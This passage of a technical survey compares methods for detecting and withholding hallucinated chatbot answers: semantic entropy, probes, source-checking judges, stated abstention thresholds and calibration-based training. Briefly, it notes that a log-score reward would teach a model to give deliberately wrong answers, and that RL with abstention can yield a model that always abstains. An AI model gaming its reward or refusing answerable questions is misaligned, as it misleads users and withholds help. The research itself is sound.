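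The entropy also describes the question rather than the particular draft. In the bridge example it is 0.90 whether the draft says 1932 or 1929, so it makes sense to check how many samples agree with the draft as well. Dividing the entropy by its maximum of 2.30 gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this does not mean a 39% chance that the answer is wrong. A developer can still rank questions by entropy and send, say, the most doubtful fifth for checking.

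Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the same calculation without grouping answers by meaning. The grouping can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service.

Longer replies need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This method also beat simpler ones, but each additional claim requires more model calls.

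### Asking the model how sure it is

The gate can also use P(True) as the score, which is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues tested this, also showing each model the other answers it had sampled. The AUROC of P(True) averaged 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy, but it seemed to improve with model size. All the models they tested date from 2023, so the gap may be smaller now.

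An even simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that ChatGPT's stated confidence on trivia questions had an expected calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.164 for a version of P(True). Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, also helped. On science exam questions, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the error from 0.234 to 0.065, perhaps because a model that has to name alternatives is less likely to assign all the probability to its first guess.

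Stated confidence did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the error was 0.389 with one guess and 0.203 with four. This is a serious weakness for a gate, because a misconception that leads a model to a false answer can also make it confident in that answer. Developers can correct scores that are too high on average, but such a correction can't separate a confident mistake from a correct answer with the same score.

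### Probes that flag invented names and dates

Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computation as sampling one, while a probe adds almost none. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details as the model writes them.

Claude labeled the training examples by searching the web for each such detail in thousands of long replies and marking it as supported or not. The probe learned to predict these labels from the activations at each token, and a detail's score is the highest score of any token in it. On long replies from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and one that also slightly modified the model had 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. The labels were imperfect, since in a separate test Claude found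 about 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of unchanged details.

The better probe caught 72% of invented details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of correct ones. If a reply contained 20 names and dates, two of them invented, the probe would flag about 1.4 of the invented ones and 1.8 of the 18 correct ones. The gate would then need about three lookups instead of 20, which is worthwhile if missing some of the errors is acceptable.

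If the gate blocked the whole reply after any flag, it would block far too many good replies. Suppose each correct detail has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a reply with 20 correct details is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. They probably aren't fully independent, so the true figure is likely lower, but still far too high.

Obeso and colleagues tried something close to this on short factual questions, stopping the model and substituting "I don't know" as soon as the probe's score for any token passed the threshold. Without the probe, Llama attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised accuracy on attempted questions, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical. Looking up the flagged answers instead would have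 saved many of the correct ones.

Probes trained on one model also worked on other models' text, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A developer without access to a commercial model's activations could therefore run that model's replies through an open model and probe the open model's activations, though this requires running a second model. Many false claims contain no invented detail, which is a harder problem. If a reply credits a real scientist with a real prize that she never won, it contains no made-up name for the probe to detect.

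### Judges that compare the answer with a source

A judge with source documents can catch that kind of error if the documents cover it. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* builds one for a shop's support assistant. GPT-4o reads the shop's policy, the conversation and the reply, then scores each sentence of the reply 0 or 1 for factual accuracy, relevance, policy compliance and coherence. A sentence fails unless it scores 1 on all four. For example, if the policy grants a 50% refund for orders 31 to 60 days old and the assistant tells a customer that an order from the last 60 days gets no refund, that sentence scores 0 for accuracy and fails.

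The judge also has to quote the line of policy behind each sentence it accepts, which makes its decisions easy to audit. But the quotation may support only part of the sentence. In the guide's example of a good reply, the assistant offers a full refund because the customer ordered the shirt within the last 30 days. The policy supports the 30-day rule, but neither the policy nor the conversation gives the date of the order. The reply still gets full marks in the example, which the judge receives as a model to follow.

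The guide's precision of 0.97 and recall of 1.00 don't support its conclusion that the judge accurately identifies hallucinations, because the code counts accurate replies as the positive class. Recall of 1.00 means that the judge passed practically every sentence from accurate replies, and precision of 0.97 means that 3% of the sentences it passed came from inaccurate ones. Neither score measures the share of hallucinations it caught. A judge that passed everything would get the same two scores if 97% of the test sentences came from accurate replies.

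### Chain-of-Self-Questioning

Some newer systems combine these signals or turn them into a full procedure. In Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a method from Şenol's *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), the model lists the pieces of information it would need before answering and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. If the average reaches the threshold, the model answers using only the pieces it accepted. Otherwise it abstains.

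Suppose a user asks which of two rivers is longer, and the model gives a score of 0.95 to the length of one river and 0.75 to the other. The average is 0.85, so the model answers if the threshold is 0.80 and abstains if it is 0.90. But the average can be high even when an essential fact scores low. Nine minor facts at 1.0 and one essential fact at 0.2 average 0.92, which passes even the strictest threshold in the study. To avoid this, one of Şenol's variants averages only the essential facts, and another also requires each essential fact to score at least 0.40.

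Şenol tested eleven models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. In the baseline, the models could reason first but had to answer every question.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 100% | 13.1% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.60 | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.70 | 94.3% | 10.8% |
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 10.5% |
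| 0.90 | 87.6% | 8.9% |

The threshold hardly matters between 0.50 and 0.80, because the models' confidence scores mostly cluster outside that range. The two variants gave similar results at 0.90. A developer who wants coverage between 88% and 94% has to set the threshold in the narrow band above 0.80, where a small change in how a model words its confidence could have a large effect.

At a threshold of 0.90, each model abstained on about 100 questions, and the baseline had answered about 69% of those correctly. If the models had abstained at random, about 87% of the withheld answers would have been correct, so the scores do help identify wrong answers. But raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes 1.6 wrong answers and 4.5 correct ones per hundred questions. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is nearly three times as bad as a withheld correct one, which is easy to accept in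 medicine but much less so in a trivia game.

These figures also show why checking is often better than abstaining. If the gate sent the 100 doubtful questions to a reliable lookup, users would keep the 69 correct answers and get corrections for the other 31. About 73 wrong answers per model would still go unchecked, because the models' confidence in them passed the threshold.

The method helped every model in the panel, and on a smaller set of 300 ordinary search questions it reduced wrong answers from 41.2% to 27.4% while still answering 83% of the questions. In the main test, eight of the eleven models scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when simply asked to answer, and the small Mistral 7B matched GPT-5.5. Models this different rarely tie so closely, so the benchmark may contain questions that nearly all of them miss or that have faulty answer keys. Either problem would limit how much any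 confidence score could help.

### The composite abstention architecture

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combines a gate based on three outside signals with an instruction to the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The signals are the share of three sampled answers that agree, the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a rephrased one, and the share of the reply's words that also appear in the supplied text. The gate subtracts their average from 1 to get a "support deficit", and blocks the answer if this exceeds 0.55. Either the gate or the model's own refusal can stop an answer.

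The main test has only 50 items, ten of each of five kinds: answerable questions, unanswerable questions, questions with conflicting sources, questions with related text that lacks the answer, and unanswerable questions with pressure to sound confident. An item counts as correct if the system gives the right answer or abstains when it should.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
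|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both the instruction and the gate. The table doesn't support this for the two stronger models, which did exactly as well with the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate improved the result by one item out of 50.

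A second test makes a better case for the gate. Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, supplied no text with them, and counted any answer as a hallucination. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 when given only the instruction, whereas the gate stopped all 100. But without supplied text, the word-overlap signal is always zero, which pushes every question towards abstention, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore shows that the gate can enforce a rule that a weak model does not reliably follow, but not that it can tell good answers from bad.

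The gate did worst when sources conflicted, letting through 70% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that it should have stopped. The models consistently followed one source, so their samples agreed, rephrasing changed little, and the words appeared in the supplied text. The lowest values among these cases were 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which would give a deficit of 0.54, just under the threshold. A slightly lower threshold would catch this borderline case but not the answers with higher agreement. Hintsanen suggests a separate check for contradictions in the sources.

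### Errors that look certain

The conflicting sources are one case of a general problem. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, just as it is when the model gives the same correct answer ten times, so no threshold can separate the two. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from the start and claim to detect only arbitrary ones.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compares errors that vary between samples with errors that repeat. As models grow, the first kind becomes much rarer, while the second stays about as common or even increases. This suggests that better models will not solve the problem. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying and 10 repeated errors on a set of questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model is still the better choice, but sampling could expose at most half of its errors, compared with 75% of the small model's.

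All four types of detector in the study had trouble detecting repeated errors. Adding a probe on a second model helped, since models often differ in which errors they repeat. The second model's knowledge matters as much as its independence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores an answer by how improbable its wording is under a second model. When Mistral-7B, which was right 66% of the time, scored answers from OLMo-7B, which was right 39% of the time, the AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for OLMo's own uncertainty. When Llama-3-8B scored answers from the almost equally accurate Qwen-7B, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for Qwen's own uncertainty.

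### Checkers that share the model's mistakes

The model that wrote a doubtful answer is a convenient checker, since the developer already has it running, but it may miss its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study on questions about medical images, models judged wrong answers from six models without being told who wrote them. They accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar weakness in mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding mistakes in its own solutions.

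A model can still usefully check its own answer if the check gives it new information. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can focus on one claim, see where several drafts disagree, and look up a source that none of them used. This is a good argument for looking up sources, but a much weaker one for asking the same model "Are you sure?"

Changing to another company's model helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two responses and measured how often they were wrong on the same items. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly on 91–93% of the items, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean independent errors. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all the leading models in the study, errors were about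 as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40).

For a gate, what matters is how many of the chatbot's errors a checker would miss. The study's measurements allow a rough estimate for questions with two possible answers, where a chatbot and checker that are both wrong must give the same answer. For example, a leading model might be right 92% of the time. The small open models in the study were right about 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models.

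| Checker | Share of the chatbot's errors missed | Share of correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors (ideal) | 8% | 8% |
| Equally accurate, error correlation 0.56 | 60% | 4% |
| Small open model, error correlation 0.07 | 45% | 33% |

The strong checker misses more than half of the errors because the same items are difficult for it too. The small model catches a few more but also flags a third of the correct answers. In the earlier example with losses of 1 and 99, a check that missed half of all faults was worth running only in a narrow band of scores, so both of these would be of limited use. Cross-checking should work better on open-ended questions, since two models that are both wrong about a date may well give different dates.

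Adding more judges does not solve this, because their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × the average error correlation. Their ten small open judges had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and got about 2.2. At Kohli's measured correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

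In Kohli's main task, nine models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This is very close to what a judge does when it compares a reply with a source, and to how semantic entropy groups answers. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the errors may be matters of interpretation, since the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. But a gate that treats unanimity as proof would be wrong about one time in eleven on such items.

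*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that small specialised scoring models and general language models erred on largely the same cases, and that passing doubtful cases from the small models to the general ones improved the results only slightly. Checking doubtful answers against sources is more promising because it brings in facts that neither model had. The judge can still misread a source, but the outcome no longer depends on a falsehood that both models learned in training.

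### Delay and cost

Hintsanen's system makes about 22 model calls per question, and Chain-of-Self-Questioning makes three or four, compared with one for an ordinary answer. Both run the full procedure on every question, even the easy ones. If a probe flagged 12% of questions and only those went through 22 further calls, the average would be 1 + 0.12 × 22, or about 3.6 calls per question. However, any errors the probe missed would go unchecked.

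Delay depends on the order of the calls as well as their number. A gate can sample ten answers at the same time, so the user waits little longer than it takes to generate the slowest one and group the answers. The stages of Chain-of-Self-Questioning must run one after another, because each uses the result of the last. Lookups triggered by a probe happen mid-reply, so the developer must either pause the text on screen or correct a sentence the user may already have read.

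## The case for letting the model apply the threshold itself

A gate that samples ten answers or calls a second model uses extra computation to get information that the chatbot may already have. If the chatbot can estimate how likely its answer is to be right, the developer could state in the prompt how bad a mistake would be and let the chatbot decide whether to answer. This takes one model call and needs no labelled examples or access to internal activations. The developer can also state different stakes for different questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

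They argue that chatbots rarely abstain because the usual way of grading them rewards guessing. If they are right, better incentives could replace much of the outside checking that developers now rely on.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of "I don't know".

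Part of the cause lies in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can only memorise it, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. To derive a minimum error rate for such facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier. It labels a text valid if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They test the classifier on a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors, and prove that

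error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is small if the model gives the texts above the cut-off about the right total probability, which pretraining encourages. The factor of 2 appears because each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but if the model mistakes an error for a valid text, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. So a model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will also write wrong ones.

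"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear in the data many times.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Later stages of training could teach it to do so. But developers choose between models largely by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing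 uncertainty. Its grading scale could still give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a fair answer with hallucinations in it 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
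| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes almost four times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher.

The table also contains some of the best evidence that a model can decide for itself when to abstain. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so it had clearly declined the harder ones. Still, it was wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer, which is not cautious enough for most purposes.

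### A penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule together with the question, which they call an open rubric. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. By Elkan's cost rule, the model should answer when p, its probability of being right, is high enough:

p > L / (1 + L).

The correctness threshold, t, is the chance of being right above which a model should answer. If a right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer give thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer if the penalty is 3, since its expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the penalty is 9, its expected score is 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1, so it should abstain. A correctness threshold of 0.75 is the same as an error threshold of 0.25.

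Moon notes that the earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, where 3 is correct. With a penalty of 2, answering improves the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Anyone who copies the prompt would therefore give contradictory instructions to a model with a 70% chance of being right, because the penalty favors answering but the threshold requires the model to abstain.

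A developer can also state the rule as a reward for abstaining, with t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't change the best decision for any p, and the instruction is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

One objection, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something. This matters more for benchmarks than for gates, because a developer who sets a threshold for an outside gate could write it into the chatbot's instructions instead, without the user having to see it.

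### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea by giving the SimpleQA questions to four of the most capable models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told the models the reward for abstaining, which served as the threshold and was set at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose.

The models moved in the right direction when the threshold changed, but they still answered many questions on which their real chance of being right was below it. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model chose to give were correct.

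Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the model abstains. Without a stated rule, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a team that looked only at accuracy would reject it.

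The experiment tested whether stated rules would encourage developers to adopt such a check. They would, because the check improved every model's score at every stated threshold. The result at a threshold of 0 comes from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers because abstaining is pointless there.

The published scores also allow a comparison that matters more for gates, between stating the rule and adding the check. These are the scores with a penalty of 1, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones:

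| Model | Neither | Stated rule only | Consistency check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models and took almost no extra computation. The check helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 considerably more than the rule did, and helped the other two about as much, but it took three model calls instead of one. Every model did best with both. So even in the experiment by the main advocates of stated thresholds, models that were given the rule still made errors that a second sample could catch.

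### Training a model to weigh its own uncertainty

Developers could go further and train the model to apply the threshold itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, training has the same flaw as the benchmarks.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer together with its confidence q, and subtract a Brier term from the usual reward. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

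reward = c − (q − c)².

In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a correct answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 receives a reward of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one receives −0.64. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.64. Claiming complete certainty would lower the expected reward to 0.6.

Damani and colleagues prove that, under their reward, a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When the stated confidence equals the true probability p, the expected reward is p², so the model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, even though that confidence is perfectly calibrated. The proof does not carry over to every scoring rule. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of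 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. The deliberately wrong answer would get 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics:

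| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. It also did better than a separate classifier that Damani and colleagues built from a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, especially in ranking answers to unfamiliar kinds of question, which is the strongest result here for keeping the estimate inside the model. They suggest that the model may benefit from reasoning about its uncertainty before stating a number, or from using the same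 internal representations for the answer and the confidence.

However, the RLCR model always gives an answer and a number, and a program still has to compare the number with t, so the paper does not show that the model can apply a threshold itself. On unfamiliar questions, the average gap of 0.21 between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy is also too wide for strict thresholds, since answers it rates at 90% could easily be right only 70% of the time.

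Other researchers have tried to train the decision itself. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning, which aims to match a model's decisions to abstain to its real chance of being right. Moon reports that decisions remained insensitive to t when it was stated in the prompt, while applying a threshold afterwards to the model's confidence improved the results. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each penalty. These models did better than an outside threshold when penalties were high, but a single model that read the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly to it. A separate model would suit a pharmacy that always uses the same threshold, but it lacks the flexibility of a threshold stated in the prompt.

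*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to decide when to answer with training a separate judge of answers. For a threshold t, the reward is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a correct answer gets 0.15 and a wrong one gets −0.85. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected reward for answering is p − t, so a perfectly trained model would answer whenever p is above t.

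Researchers trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at two unseen thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85. They ran four versions of the training, three times each. In one version, the prompts stated different thresholds but the reward always used 0.75, to test whether tying the reward to the stated threshold helped. None of the changes gave a consistent gain.

Terven and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and trained an add-on to a second copy of it to predict whether an answer was correct. On the same answers to TriviaQA questions, this separate judge did better than a calibrated P(True) score from the original model. Coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the share of wrong answers among those given fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per hundred questions, that is about 26 correct answers instead of 16, with between 4 and 5 wrong ones in both cases.

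This comparison is not a fair one, because the judge trained on 2,000 questions and the answering model on only 504. The judge also scored below always abstaining on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Longer training might have helped the answering model, but Moon cites evidence that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can produce a model that always abstains. Always abstaining is the safest policy for a weak model facing heavy penalties.

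### Moon's test of threshold compliance

A model may abstain more when given a scoring rule because it is applying the threshold, or only because the rule allows abstaining. Moon's study distinguishes these explanations, and its results are the most serious evidence against relying on stated thresholds. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), saved at different stages of training. Moon stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

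At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. Larger open models gave similar results:

| Model | Abstention without the line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | Abstention with the line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
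| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

A defender of stated thresholds could reply that a model may be obeying the threshold even if its abstention rate stays flat. If it gives nearly all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain on them at both 0.5 and 0.9. Moon accepts that this could explain the results with the extra line. But the model's estimates would have to be far too pessimistic, since a calibrated score could select almost half of the same questions, with 71% of them answered correctly. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B also had plenty of room to abstain more, but their abstention rose by only about 3 points.

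The results without the line are harder to defend, because abstention fell by 5.5 points on average as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the opposite of what the rule requires. Some versions declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one. Those decisions cannot both follow from the same estimate of the chance of being right. This inconsistency affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for the worst version.

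Moon then gave the model the probability that its answer was correct, so it did not have to estimate one. The prompt also included the answer and the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 0.7, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They scored 0.18 when the prompt contained no question or answer. Some of them appeared to weigh their own judgement of the answer against the stated probability, so the test does not measure rule-following alone.

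Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on this test, but both barely changed how often they abstained on real questions. A model that can compare two numbers in a prompt evidently won't always make the same comparison with its own uncertainty.

The wording of the rule had a larger effect than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the model abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. It abstained 55% of the time when simply told to say "I don't know" when unsure, with no threshold. A developer who tested only one wording could easily conclude that the model was following the threshold when it was mostly responding to the wording.

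Moon compared the extra line with a threshold applied outside the model. For this, the model had to answer every question. Moon recalibrated its P(True) score with labelled answers from the same set of questions, and passed only the answers that scored above t:

| Threshold | Answered with the extra line | Of these, correct | Answered with the outside threshold | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
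| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold adjusts coverage as a developer would want, and a stricter setting can never increase the number of questions answered. At 0.5 it was clearly better, scoring about 0.18 per question on the penalty scale compared with 0.05 for the extra line. At 0.75 there was no clear difference. At 0.9 the outside threshold had a small advantage, but neither method scored much better than always abstaining.

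That advantage depended on the labelled answers. When Moon calibrated the score on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the outside threshold let the model answer 29% of the questions at 0.75 and did worse than both the extra line and always abstaining. When the score was calibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the outside threshold was too cautious but still beat the extra line at 0.5, with no clear difference at 0.75. A developer who can't label examples of every kind of question would therefore do better to calibrate on the harder ones, because the mistakes are then more likely to be unnecessary abstentions than wrong answers.

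Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the threshold, using examples at 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in its training examples. Another version, trained on examples at four thresholds, did much better. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions were almost always consistent. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, this version answered 93% of questions at 0.75. Similar training on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced a positive score at 0.75 even though that threshold was not in the training examples, so the failures on OLMo 3 may not be general.

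### What a test on current frontier models would settle

All of Moon's models are small by current standards, and larger models show signs of following thresholds better. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, none of Moon's four fully trained small models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, while the frontier models of late 2025 generally did on the original SimpleQA. But a model can respond to a threshold without applying it correctly. In a study by Kumaran and colleagues that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, yet it still abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

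Kalai and colleagues did not vary the line permitting abstention separately from the threshold, so their experiment can't show how much of the abstention came from permission alone. Running Moon's design on current frontier models would fill this gap and should be inexpensive, since the whole Kalai experiment cost about $2,800. The test would need to measure whether coverage falls as t rises, whether the answers given are right more often than t, and whether the model scores higher when it applies the threshold itself than when an outside threshold is applied to its recalibrated confidence.

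Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions at a threshold of 0.9, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and abstaining scores 0. If 37 answers are right, it scores 37 − 9 × 3 = 10, which is better than always abstaining. If only 33 are right, it scores 33 − 9 × 7 = −30. A model with the second result could still be useful if it answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose. The developer could test stricter thresholds, such as 0.97, on labelled examples to find one that gives 90% accuracy, as they would with an uncalibrated score. If the number of questions answered hardly changed with the threshold, as in Moon's models, this adjustment would not work, and the developer would need to apply a threshold outside the model.

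The test should also include ordinary changes in wording, because a request for brevity affected Moon's trained model. Users often make such requests, and some might tell the chatbot that mistakes don't matter. Those instructions could affect how the model applies a threshold in its prompt, whereas a program that compares a score with 0.9 applies the same threshold whatever the user writes.

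## The case for asking a question or answering in part

The gates described so far either give an answer or withhold it, which assumes that the request has one meaning, but requests often have several. When a model's sampled answers disagree about the year a bridge opened, as in the earlier example, the model may be guessing, or the question may be ambiguous. If trains first crossed in 1932 and cars in 1934, both dates are right, and the user hasn't said which one they want.

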